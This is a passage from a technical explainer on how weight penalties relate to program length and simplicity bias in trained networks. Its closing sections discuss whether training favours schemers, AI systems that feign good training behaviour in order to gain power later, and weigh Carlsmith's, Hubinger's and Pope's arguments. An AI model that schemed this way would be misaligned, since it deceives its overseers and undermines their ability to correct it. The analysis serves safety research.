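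In general, the position takes log₂ W bits plus a constant, so the whole list takes about W log₂ W bits when W is large. The list is a program for f, so K can't be much larger than that. The network must therefore have at least about K/log₂ K non-zero weights. On a grid, each of them adds at least δ^p to the norm, which gives the lower bound in the theorem.

The proof requires that, once unused neurons are removed, only finitely many networks have a norm below any given bound. This fails for real-valued weights, as Boué's one-parameter formula showed. Musat points out that it also fails for fractions, since a fraction between 0 and 1 can have an arbitrarily long numerator and denominator.

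### Storing a program in the pattern of zeros

For the other direction, an earlier version of the paper stored a program of n bits in n weights, with a positive weight for each 1 and a negative weight for each 0. This left a factor of about log₂ K between its lower and upper bounds. The later version needs fewer non-zero weights because it stores the program in their positions.

For example, there are 1,000! ways to place 1,000 non-zero weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 grid with exactly one in each row and column. Choosing one of these patterns therefore records about 8,500 bits with only 1,000 non-zero weights. The zeros add nothing to the norm, but they carry the information because they determine where the non-zero weights can be.

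The construction uses a b × b block of weights, of which k have the value δ and the rest are zero. We number every possible pattern, and the program's bits give the number of the pattern to use. The network then has to read its own weights, which a looped network can do with a small circuit that Musat writes out in full.

The circuit keeps two pointers, one for the current row and one for the current column. For each row i there is a hidden neuron

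ReLU(Wᵢ₁c₁ + … + Wᵢ_b c_b + δrᵢ − δ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the column pointer is at j and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ does the same for the row pointer. If the pointers are at row i and column j, this neuron outputs Wᵢⱼ + δ − δ = Wᵢⱼ. In every other row the neuron receives Wₗⱼ − δ, which is zero or negative, so it outputs 0. Each pass through the loop therefore reads one entry of the block. The column pointer then moves on by one, and when it wraps around, the row pointer moves too. After b² passes the network has read the whole block.

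The reader circuit writes these entries into the network's context, the sequence of symbols it can attend to. A second circuit then decodes them into the program and runs it on the input. This circuit uses three attention heads and weights of −1, 0 and 1 to simulate a fixed general-purpose computer. It is the same for every program, so it adds a fixed amount to the network's norm.

The reader has at most 11b + 10 non-zero weights besides the k in the block. The block's width b must be large enough that each position encodes nearly log₂ n bits, but it must grow more slowly than n/log₂ n, or the reader would need as many non-zero weights as the program. A width of n/(log₂ n)² meets both requirements. The number of non-zero weights then approaches n/log₂ n, and nearly all of them have the smallest possible size, δ. When the block holds the shortest program for f, n equals K and the norm matches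 the lower bound.

### Why the earlier disagreements disappear

Weight decay could favor networks with long descriptions because many tiny weights can add almost nothing to the squared norm. If the weights are restricted to multiples of a fixed step, each non-zero weight adds at least the square of that step. With a step of 0.01, a million non-zero weights give a squared norm of at least 100.

In the thermometer example, with 10,000 identical inputs and real-valued weights, the equal split has a squared norm of 0.0001. If weights must be multiples of 0.01, the smallest possible squared norm is 0.01, reached by giving exactly 100 inputs a weight of 0.01 and the other 9,900 a weight of zero. The L2 norm is still lower with 100 non-zero weights than with one, so this restriction limits the disagreement between norm and description length without removing it. If all non-zero weights have sizes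 between δ and M, the sum of |weight|^p lies between δ^p and M^p times the number of non-zero weights. For sizes between 0.01 and 1 and p = 2, these bounds differ by a factor of 10,000.

The theorem is sharper than this because it compares the best networks for each function. When the program is long enough, the best network stores it in weights of the smallest size, so the norm counts the same weights for every p.

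A minimum penalty per non-zero weight also excludes the two-layer network that computes parity by averaging over all directions. For 128 inputs, its 5 × 10³⁸ neurons have 129 non-zero weights each, so a minimum of 0.0001 per weight would raise the network's total penalty from 640 to at least 6 × 10³⁶.

Looping gives another way to compute parity with a small norm. A looped transformer can read one input per pass and remember only whether the number of −1s so far is even or odd. By a rough count of the weights in Musat's simulation, this takes a few hundred, all of them 1 or −1, and the same weights work for ten inputs or ten million. With more inputs, the two-layer ReLU network needed a larger norm, but the looped network needs only more passes, which add to neither the norm nor the program length. Similarly, a loop can apply the tent function a million times using only the weights for one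 tent and a counter.

The fixed architecture therefore contributed to the disagreement over parity as much as the norm did. The lookup table tests the grid alone more cleanly, because random labels follow no rule that a loop could compute.

### Why 753 and 100 are not on the same scale

For a random table of n = 10,000 bits, the theorem's formula gives 10,000/log₂(10,000), or about 753. Two-layer networks with real-valued weights can store such a table with a total weight of order √n, which is 100. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the grid makes the table require about seven times as much weight. The 753 is a number of weights, each with a penalty of δ^p. At a step of 0.01, their squares add up to about 0.075. The 100 is a sum of the sizes of real-valued neurons, and it leaves out constants and logarithms.

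Unlike the values themselves, their growth rates don't depend on the units. If the table grows from 10,000 to a million bits, √n increases tenfold, while n/log₂ n increases 67-fold.

The real-valued network keeps its squared norm growing slowly by making each weight smaller as it adds more of them. It has about n weights, and the sum of their squares is of order √n, so a typical weight has a size of about n^(−1/4). That is 0.1 for 10,000 labels, 0.03 for a million and 0.01 for 100 million. On a grid with a step of 0.01, the weights can't shrink any further, so beyond 100 million labels the squared norm has to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

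### How large K has to be

No one has achieved the figure of 753 either. A block with width n/(log₂ n)² has fewer than n entries, too few to store n bits, unless n is above 65,536. Smaller programs need a wider block relative to their length. For 10,000 bits, the width that minimizes the total gives about 3,700 non-zero weights, with 2,000 in the block and 1,700 in the reader. This is far fewer than one weight per bit, but about five times what the formula gives.

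The formula becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a billion bits it gives 33 million weights, whereas the construction needs about 76 million. It doesn't apply to short programs. For the 56-bit parity program prod(x), it gives about 10 weights, far fewer than the simulated computer needs to run anything. Differences of a few characters, such as those between the programs for different modular addition circuits, are also smaller than the effect of changing the programming language. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two tiny programs has the smaller norm.

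A fine grid makes the problem worse, because most of the reader's weights have size 1 rather than δ. With a step of 0.01, the block that stores 10,000 bits has a squared norm below 1, while the reader's is more than 900. The stored program's norm eventually exceeds the reader's as n grows, but with this step and a block of width n/(log₂ n)², that happens only when log₂ n is above about 90,000. A narrower block reaches that point at a much smaller n, but stores fewer bits per weight. These figures describe one construction, and a better one might use smaller weights for the reader. Still, they show that at realistic sizes the norm may depend mostly on the machinery that the architecture requires.

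### A penalty that depends on the answer

The theorem about exact functions does not directly cover training, which minimises a loss plus a penalty. Musat extends it with a standard idea from data compression. One can transmit a dataset by sending a function f and then whatever f fails to predict. The total length is K(f) plus the number of bits needed for the data given f. The second term is the usual training loss, measured in bits and summed over all the examples. The best function by this standard minimises the total.

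Weight decay adds λN instead of K. Since N is close to δ^p · K/log₂ K, the two penalties match if λ is about δ^(−p) times the logarithm of the complexity. Musat proves that if

λ ≈ δ^(−p) · log₂(length of the best total description)

then the function with the lowest penalised loss also has a total description whose length is, in the limit, the shortest possible. For a best total of one million bits, a step of 0.01 and p = 2, this gives λ of about 200,000 bits per unit of squared norm.

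Choosing λ this way requires knowing the length of the best description in advance, but a rough guess is enough. Guessing two million bits instead of one million raises the logarithm from 19.9 to 20.9, about 5 percent. The result also compares only total lengths, so the function that weight decay selects could have a longer program than the best one and make up for it by predicting the data better.

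### What training can be expected to find

These results concern global optima over every allowed architecture and every setting of the weights. No training method can find these optima in general. If a procedure always returned the smallest norm for a function, we could use the theorem to estimate K from its output, and no program can compute such estimates reliably for all functions. Training might still come close on particular tasks, but whether it does is an empirical question.

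An experiment with a different objective suggests that finding the minimum can be hard. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, construct a description-length objective for transformers with its own guarantee of near-optimal compression in the limit. On an algorithmic task, a low-complexity solution that generalised well scored best on this objective, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

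The classical interpretation of weight decay starts from a probability distribution over weights, which gives each function a probability, the chance that random weights compute it. If simple functions were much more probable, that alone would explain a preference for them, without any argument about optimisation. An earlier version of Musat's paper claimed that the distribution over functions comes close to Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, under which each extra bit of program length halves a function's probability. But the calculation allowed networks of every size, and the probabilities then have no finite total, because even the network with all weights at zero counts once for each size.

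The later version proves a negative result. Draw every weight independently from the same distribution, let the network grow without limit, and allow the distribution to change with the network's size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the norm exceeds any fixed bound with a probability that approaches 1. If the expected number stays finite, the network almost certainly does nothing. To emit a symbol or to halt, it needs some internal coordinate with both a non-zero weight going in and a non-zero weight reading it out. With d weights in total and μ non-zero ones on average, the chance that such a coordinate exists is at most about

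2μ²/d

For a million weights with 100 non-zero on average, this is 2 percent, and for a billion weights it is 0.002 percent. Sparse random networks are too disconnected to compute anything, so this kind of distribution can't assign a fixed probability to each short program. The agreement between norm and program length holds for the best network, but not necessarily for typical ones.

Networks without loops behave better in this respect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that classify strings of bits and found that the architecture already gives simple functions a high prior probability. By combining that prior with how well each function fits the data, they accurately predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent would learn.

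### Circuits instead of programs

Jacot's theorem concerns residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its result to a running total. The networks can have any width and depth, and he measures their complexity with a more complicated version of R_lin, his weighted L1 measure that is unaffected by rescaling.

The description compared with the norm is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates whose input and output are in binary. A finite circuit can only approximate most real-valued functions, so a function's difficulty is measured by how fast the smallest circuit grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. If it grows like ε^(−γ), a larger γ means a harder function. With γ = 3, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many gates.

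The theorem applies when γ is above 2, which Jacot calls "harder than Monte Carlo". Averaging random samples reaches an error of ε after about 1/ε² samples, and in this regime the sampling takes less computation than the circuit. This matters for sums of many parts, such as the output of a neural network. If a function is the sum of 1,000 equally complex parts, approximating each part separately and adding the results takes 1,000 times as many gates as one would expect from the complexity of the parts. Picking parts at random, and evaluating many of them roughly and a few precisely, keeps the total number of gates within a constant factor of the sum of the complexities, whatever the number of parts.

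Under this condition, a set-up with small circuits can be translated into one with small weights, and vice versa. To turn circuits into a ResNet, Jacot takes circuits that approximate the function with errors of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and writes the function as the sum of successive corrections. The ResNet converts the real-valued input into the binary digits of nearby grid points and runs each circuit on them, computing "and" as a minimum, "or" as a maximum and "not" as a change of sign. It then interpolates between the results.

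To convert the ResNet back into a circuit, one removes connections at random, as in the derivation of R_lin. A ResNet of complexity R keeps about R²/ε² connections, and each takes a modest number of gates, up to logarithmic factors.

Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can make it larger. Suppose the best circuit for an error of ε has ε^(−3) gates. The corrections get smaller as the circuits get larger, so the ResNet's complexity is only about ε^(−2). Removing connections then gives a circuit of about (ε^(−2))²/ε² = ε^(−6) gates, which is the square of the original number. At an error of 0.1, a circuit of 1,000 gates could become one of a million. Minimising the weighted norm therefore guarantees a circuit with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose circuits have very irregular intermediate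 steps, and he shows that the increase is much smaller for functions composed of smooth pieces.

The theorem also includes a term for smoothness, which has no counterpart in circuit size. A circuit needs only a few gates to test whether a number is above zero. A ResNet's complexity is at least its steepest slope, so for inputs between 0 and 1, a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001 has a complexity of at least 1,000. A jump has no finite complexity. Two-layer networks needed a large norm to fit different labels on nearly identical inputs for the same reason, so depth does not remove this disagreement.

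As evidence that the regime is relevant, Jacot cites measurements in which the error of language models fell very slowly with more data, roughly as the amount of data to the power −0.095. His formula for the error rate then gives a γ of about 19. The comparison is rough, because the formula is for squared error and assumes that training finds nearly the best circuit.

Jacot has no theorem about gradient descent, and his weighted norm is not the penalty that weight decay applies. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying every possibility. He hopes that allowing real-valued weights makes the problem easier whenever the circuit breaks down into simpler ones that training can find separately.

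### Which descriptions the smallest norm tracks

A more restricted architecture gives a more restricted kind of description. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied two-layer networks on inputs of zeros and ones, with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1. These networks correspond to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join conditions with "or". Each condition joins inputs or their negations with "and", as in "(A and not B) or (B and C)". Each hidden neuron checks one condition, and the smallest weight norm that can represent a function corresponds to the length of its shortest DNF formula.

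This proof that norm and description length agree for an ordinary feedforward network gives parity an extremely long description. Every condition in the formula must mention every input, because flipping an unmentioned input would change the parity but leave the condition satisfied. Each condition therefore covers a single input combination, and the formula needs one for each of the 2^(d−1) combinations with the right parity.

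| Network | Description it tracks | Description of the parity of 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer, weights on a grid | Program | 7 characters, for any number of inputs |
| Deep ResNet, weighted L1 norm | Circuit | About 400 gates |
| Two layers, weights −1, 0 and 1 | DNF formula | About 6 × 10³¹ inputs and negated inputs |

The peer-reviewed paper *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* covers a case between the ternary networks and the looped transformers. It compares networks that have any pattern of connections, floating-point numbers and unlimited running time with sets of Boolean rules that update their variables step by step. The sizes of the smallest network and the smallest rule set are polynomially related, and translating rules into a network increases the size by only a constant factor. This result is about size, not norm, but when weights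 lie on a grid, the norm equals the number of weights up to constant factors.

In all of these cases, minimizing the norm gives the shortest description in a language that the architecture determines. If the network can't loop, a program in a general-purpose language can be far shorter, as it is for parity.

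## Which ranking do trained networks follow?

Trained networks can differ from the optima in the previous section's theorems because the training objective trades fit against the penalty and because the optimizer may stop far from the objective's optimum. In the modular addition experiments, training with a matching penalty approached the predicted largest margin, but researchers rarely know the optimum in advance. Most experiments therefore provide evidence about either the objective or the optimizer, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

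### Starting from the right answer

One way to test an objective separately is to start from a network that is already correct and see whether optimization leaves it there. Abudy and colleagues did this with small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. They used six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, and another adds the same number of c's at the end. Dyck-1 consists of well-matched brackets of one type, and Dyck-2 allows two types. The last two are nested sums of ones and a tiny fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they started from a network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones.

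They then optimized networks on 500 random strings per language, using the loss alone or adding a penalty on L1, L2 or the length of the network in bits. They computed this length with the fraction code from the linear examples, counting units and activations as well as connections. The test set contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its probability. Abudy and colleagues calculated the best possible loss on this set and reported how far each network's loss was above it.

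The first two experiments used an evolutionary search, which changes networks at random and tends to keep those with better objective values. The search could change the architecture as well as the weights in the first experiment, but only weights and biases in the second. The third experiment used gradient descent. The table gives the results of the first two experiments on Dyck-1.

| Search on Dyck-1 | Penalty | Code, bits | Sum of squared weights | Training loss, bits | Test gap |
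|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network | – | 113 | 15.0 | 1,544 | 0.0% |
| Architecture and weights | Description length | 113 | 10.0 | 1,544 | 0.1% |
| | L1 | 753 | 31.5 | 1,488 | 7.5% |
| | L2 | 1,140 | 24.7 | 1,479 | 10.7% |
| | None | 353 | 189.1 | 1,506 | 15.1% |
| Weights only | Description length | 113 | 10.0 | 1,544 | 0.1% |
| | L1 | 259 | 8.3 | 1,537 | 1.1% |
| | L2 | 408 | 5.3 | 1,537 | 1.2% |
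| | None | 355 | 125.0 | 1,534 | 1.3% |

In the first experiment, the L2 network takes 1,027 more bits to describe than the exact network and lowers the training loss by only 65 bits, so it is worse under an objective that counts bits. But the sum of its squared weights is only about 10 higher, so it is better under the L2 objective at any penalty strength below about 6.7. Its extra units fit chance patterns in the 500 training strings, which makes its predictions worse on the full test set.

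With the architecture fixed, the L2 network has smaller weights and a lower training loss than the exact network in all six languages, so no strength of the L2 penalty can make the exact weights optimal. The L2 network's code is 1.6 to 3.6 times as long as the exact network's. This result about the objective holds even if the search never found the optimum, because one better network is enough to prove it. It applies only to the weights Abudy and colleagues started from, since a rescaled network might compute the same function with a smaller norm.

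The test gaps of about 1 percent with a fixed architecture are specific to Dyck-1. On the two simplest languages, the gaps were at most 0.2 percent under every penalty, but the L2 gaps were 5.1 percent on nested sums, 11.2 percent on Dyck-2 and 39.3 percent on the English fragment. The L1 gaps on those three languages were smaller, at 0.4, 2.8 and 12.7 percent. The gap under the description-length penalty never exceeded 0.8 percent.

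The comparison favours description length partly because most of the exact networks came from work that minimised it. The Dyck-1 network came from an earlier search with the same penalty, and those for three other languages came from earlier work by Lan and colleagues. Only the networks for nested sums and English were built by hand. For these two, the description-length search found much shorter networks, with 431 bits instead of 967 and 414 instead of 870. The shorter English network had a test gap of 2.0 percent, as did the one for Dyck-2, which needed 327 bits instead of 579 and lost only 9 bits of fit on the training strings. With limited data, the network with the shortest total description may therefore also only approximate the rule.

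### Why gradient descent cannot count bits

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the objective changes when that weight changes slightly. Under the fraction code, a weight of 1/10 takes 12 bits, 0.1001 takes 51 and 1/5 takes 10. The length jumps from one fraction to the next, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Adding or removing a unit also makes the length jump.

The third experiment therefore compared only L1, L2 and no penalty, on the three languages for which Abudy and colleagues had exact networks with differentiable activations, whose slope gradient descent can use. After 1,000 passes through the data with L2, the Dyck-1 network's squared weights had fallen only from 104.6 to 100.9, but its approximate code had grown from 148 bits to 4,874. The test gap rose from 0.8 to 4.4 percent.

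Most of the growth in bits is weak evidence about L2, because the network's description grew to 4,876 bits even without a penalty. Almost any small change to a weight turns a round number into a long fraction, and a code that rounded the weights would remove much of the difference. The increase in the test gap is better evidence, since the gap rose only to 1.0 percent without a penalty. The L2 network fitted the training strings worse than before, so the penalty did harm here by shrinking useful weights rather than by encouraging memorization.

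A differentiable objective doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shaw et al. used one that followed description length, but standard optimizers failed to find the solution it ranked best. Their objective is differentiable because it measures the description length of the weights with a smooth probability distribution, a mixture of bell curves that adapts to the weights.

It is unclear how well results from these small recurrent networks apply to large ones. The search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per run, for networks whose full description takes between 100 and 3,000 bits. It could also choose activations suited to the tasks, such as the remainder modulo 3, which make short solutions easier to write. The listed settings include only one random seed, and Abudy and colleagues have not tested the method on transformers. More training data should also shrink the gaps, because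 chance patterns in the sample average out. Still, the experiments show that a network with a small norm and a good fit can have a long description and make worse predictions, even when its architecture can express the rule exactly.

### Late generalization under other penalties

If the optimizer has enough time, the choice of penalty can decide which kind of simple solution it reaches. Notsawo and colleagues prove that the delay they found in linear models with an L1 penalty also arises under other weak penalties, given assumptions about the loss near the starting weights. Once the network fits the training data, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, and the penalty slowly moves the weights towards the solution that it ranks first among those that fit. This second phase takes a number of steps proportional to

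1/(αβ)

where α is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. If that solution also predicts new data well, generalization arrives late, as in grokking.

Their sparse example, the linear model from the earlier section on L1, has 100 weights, of which five are non-zero, and only 30 measurements. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, the L1 penalty moves a weight by about one millionth per step, so correcting a weight that is off by 1 takes about a million steps. The training error fell to about 0.000001 long before the weights approached their correct values. At 32 bits per weight, the recovered solution takes about 186 bits to describe, including the positions of its five non-zero values, while the first fit, with 100 non-zero values, takes 3,200.

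Low-rank solutions need a different penalty. Notsawo and colleagues hid 30 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2, which has only 36 free parameters, and trained a model to fill in the hidden entries. They penalized the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. With a learning rate α = 0.1 and penalty strength β = 0.0001, the penalty removes about 0.00001 from each singular value per step once the model fits the visible entries. The smallest singular values reached zero first, and the model eventually recovered the hidden entries. With an L1 penalty, the model generalized late in this way only if the matrix was also extremely sparse.

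In these linear examples, the penalised problem has no misleading local minima, so the solution that training reaches is evidence about the optimum. With L2, however, if the starting weights are large, the error on new data can drop abruptly late in training because the weights shrink, even though the solution is still wrong. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". A late improvement therefore doesn't prove that the network has found the rule.

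They also trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a trained embedding on addition modulo 97, using 40 percent of the 9,409 pairs. It generalized late under L1, L2 and nuclear-norm penalties, and in each case a smaller αβ meant a longer delay. Under L1, the L2 norm rose during training while the network continued to answer new sums correctly, so the L2 norm is not a reliable sign of generalization when training penalizes something else.

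The efficiency account compares norms at equal scores, so the rising norm does not show that the rule needs larger weights than the lookup table. It also does not show that the L1 runs reached the smallest possible L1 norm, because the network is nonlinear and nobody has calculated that minimum.

If training stops early, the network may not follow any penalty's ranking. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, 1/(αβ) is a million steps. This is only a rough guide for AdamW, because the theorem covers plain gradient descent. A much shorter run would leave little time for the second phase, so the result would depend more on the starting weights and the architecture.

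Architecture can even replace the penalty. Notsawo and colleagues wrote each weight of the linear model as a product of several trained numbers and started them small. Gradient descent recovered the sparse solution without a penalty. Using more factors reduced the number of measurements needed but made training longer. Large starting values removed this advantage, but adding a little L2 penalty to a product of more than two factors brought late generalization back.

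### Training with few non-zero weights

Training can also set weights to zero directly, instead of relying on a penalty to do so. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

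They then compared sparse and ordinary dense models on 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss below a target, and counted the connections among the remaining parts. At the same loss on the training data, the sparse models needed about one-sixteenth as many connections. The circuit for the quotation mark task had nine connections between 12 parts, including one neuron that detected quotes and another that distinguished the two types.

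So training without the limit followed the L0 ranking much less closely, but the comparison doesn't show that the dense runs missed a sparse solution in their own architecture. The sparse models have far more weights in total and need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, tightening the limit also made predictions worse.

The sparse runs may not have reached the L0 optimum either. Training kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, without testing other patterns of zeros. Gao and colleagues write that their method probably explores these patterns inefficiently and leaves many neurons inactive, so they forced most neurons to keep at least four non-zero weights. The experiment therefore compares what the optimizer reaches with and without a limit on non-zero weights, but doesn't establish how few the task needs.

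The number of non-zero weights (L0) also differs from the number of bits needed to describe a network. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same L0 had a lower loss and smaller circuits. The larger model takes more bits to describe because each non-zero weight has more possible positions. Recording the positions of a million non-zero weights takes about 11.4 million bits in a model with a billion weights and about 13.4 million in one with four billion. The models also had a dense 2,048 × 2,048 table, not counted toward the limit on non-zero weights, for predicting the next token from the last one alone.

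Each remaining weight in a sparse network may be easier to explain, which is a different kind of simplicity from having a short description. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained across the whole training distribution, not just in one task, far more than in dense models.

### Do networks favour functions with short descriptions?

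The experiments so far describe weights, but a network with a long list of weights could still compute a function with a short description. Researchers therefore also measure the complexity of the function itself. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in the bit-string study from the previous section, using functions that give a yes or no answer for every string of seven bits. Each function is a list of 128 answers, one for each string. They estimated its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which, like the size of a compressed file, is lower when the list has many repeated patterns.

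They first drew the weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. They then trained networks on 64 of the strings until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and most of them do no better than chance on the other 64 strings. The trained networks usually computed simple functions, and they predicted well when the target function was also simple.

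In networks that used tanh, an activation that flattens out for large inputs, raising the spread of the random starting weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. Training usually found functions simpler than the target at a spread of 1 and more complex than the target at 8. Even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that the network still tended to produce them. In ReLU networks, changing the spread had almost no effect, which fits the fact that, biases aside, multiplying all their weights by the same positive number does not change the classification.

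This is evidence that training tends to reach functions with short descriptions, but it is based on the fraction of all weight settings that compute each function, not on each function's smallest norm. A function might have one implementation with tiny weights and still be improbable because almost any change to those weights alters the function. Complexity also sets only an upper limit on probability, so complex functions are improbable but simple ones need not be probable. Parity may be a simple function that is improbable, since many networks have difficulty representing it.

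The strength of the preference for simple functions depends on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of noisy parity problems, reviews recent work on this. In one 2026 study, transformers preferred simple functions of a few input bits so strongly that the researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn. Other researchers designed activations that make networks favour complex functions instead.

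Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a more precise prediction about how the preference changes with the amount of data. For a rule that takes L bits to describe and wastes D bits per example compared with the best possible predictions, the total cost on N examples is

L + N · D

Suppose one rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and another has L = 2,000 and D = 0.1. The first has the lower total up to 4,750 examples, after which the second does. This crossover resembles the critical dataset size at which weight decay starts to favour a rule over a lookup table, except that the totals here are in bits.

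Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise. Its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. A pattern in the last column of pixels could reveal which source an image came from, and hence how far to trust its colour, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use it. The theory predicted that, as the data grew, there would be a switch from colour to shape when colour was the competing clue, and from shape to a combination that used the patterns when those were available. Marty and colleagues report that the trained networks switched features in the same order as the best compressor. More data can therefore make a network more reliable by ruling out a shortcut, or less reliable by making a complicated clue worth learning.

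The experiment compares what the optimizer reaches with an estimated optimum for total description length. The estimate uses prequential coding, which encodes the labels in blocks, each with a model trained on the earlier blocks. A rule that this kind of network needs many examples to learn therefore gets a long code, even if, like parity, it takes seven characters to write. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a rule's code length depends on the knowledge built into the learning algorithm. Agreement with this measure is therefore weaker evidence for a preference for short programs than it first appears.

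## What does this change in arguments that training favours schemers?

A schemer is an AI system that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether ordinary training would produce schemers. According to one argument, it would, because a schemer can be simpler than other models with the same training score. This argument works only if training favours simpler models, and whether it does depends on which kind of simplicity is meant.

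### The simplicity argument

If a model understands that it is in training and that behaving well there is a way to gain power, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well. A model that isn't a schemer needs a more specific goal to score as highly, such as following instructions honestly. Many more goals therefore work for schemers, and the simplest of these is probably simpler than any that works for other models, so training that favours simple models would probably favour schemers.

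Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a toy version in which a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal, and only the goal differs between models. Carlsmith doubts that only the goal differs. A schemer also has to work out why reward serves its goal and when to stop cooperating, and this reasoning may need extra parameters.

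Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity, which Hubinger uses, is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it is close to Kolmogorov complexity. Parameter simplicity, which Carlsmith mostly uses, is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Trivial simplicity is just a high prior probability, which makes "simpler models are likelier" true by definition. None of the three is a weight norm, but parameter simplicity is closest to L0, whereas plain weight decay penalises L2.

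Carlsmith thinks training selects for simplicity mainly because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free to earn reward in other ways. This argument supports selection for re-writing simplicity only to the extent that short programs also need few parameters. He also mentions evidence that random weights tend to produce simple functions, but had not looked into it in depth.

### How large the advantage could be

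Carlsmith also estimated how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a schemer with a one-parameter goal would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model's capacity.

But a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, because it has to understand what its training rewards. It saves only the difference between pointing to one known concept and pointing to another. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code takes at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. If training rewards something simple, such as collecting gold coins, the schemer has little to save.

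A saving of fifty bits is less than the length of the parity program prod(x), and a change of programming language could easily outweigh it. In the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, the circuit for choosing a closing quotation mark had nine connections, so six extra circuits of that size would also cancel the saving. But a schemer might not need extra circuits if the model already has suitable ones for its ordinary tasks.

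Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals but that the difference may be quite small. In *New report* (2023), which announces his report, he guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs this benefit. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for models that are goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, aware of their situation and trained with standard methods. His main reason is that so many different goals would motivate scheming. That argument is separate from simplicity, so his estimate doesn't depend much on whether small norms go with short programs. Arguments that rely on program length, like Hubinger's, depend on it much more.

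### Storing against computing

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, commented under the announcement that parameter simplicity counts against schemers. Every computation in a network needs a circuit, and every circuit restricts the values that the weights can take. A schemer has to hold a goal and reason from it that it should do well in training, before it works out how. A direct solution skips the goal and the reasoning. There are many possible goals, but in Pope's view needing those circuits rules out far more weight settings than the variety of goals adds. He compared this to an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers and deletes it before drawing the picture the user asked for. Many different llamas are possible, but far more networks have early layers that do nothing in particular.

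Pope added that program length ignores running time, so a short program that runs for a long time can count as simple. He also expects networks to favour shallow computations. Suppose two solutions use the same number of weights, but one is a chain of eight steps and the other is two separate chains of four. In a network with 12 layers, there are 495 ways to assign the eight steps to different layers in order, but 495 × 495, or about 245,000, ways to place the two short chains, so more weight settings implement the parallel solution.

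Hubinger replied that the direct solution also has the hard task of working out how to do well in training. A model that aims directly at a good score has to store many details about what training rewards, while a schemer can derive them from its goal and its knowledge of the world. Carlsmith treated Pope's point as a "speed argument", his term for the claim that training penalises the extra reasoning schemers do. He thinks this may be part of the best single argument against scheming, if training also reliably reaches the model it favours, but he was less confident than Pope on both points.

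Hubinger's reply assumes that deriving an answer is simpler than storing it. This is often true if simplicity is measured in bits, but it can be false if it is measured by the norm. In the parity example, a two-layer ReLU network can store thousands of answers with far smaller weights than it needs to compute the rule. We therefore can't infer the size of the norm from a schemer's short goal or from a long list of details about training.

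These results don't establish Pope's view either, because he counts constraints on weights, whereas weight decay penalises their size. Of the two-layer networks for parity, the one with vastly more neurons had the smaller norm. A network can also run for longer without larger weights, as a looped transformer does. A language model that writes out its reasoning similarly reuses its weights for every word, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily need more weights than a short one. Pope's argument is therefore strongest for reasoning that has to happen within a single pass through the network. Beyond that, the main question is whether scheming needs circuits that a capable planner would not have anyway.

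### Is program length the right measure?

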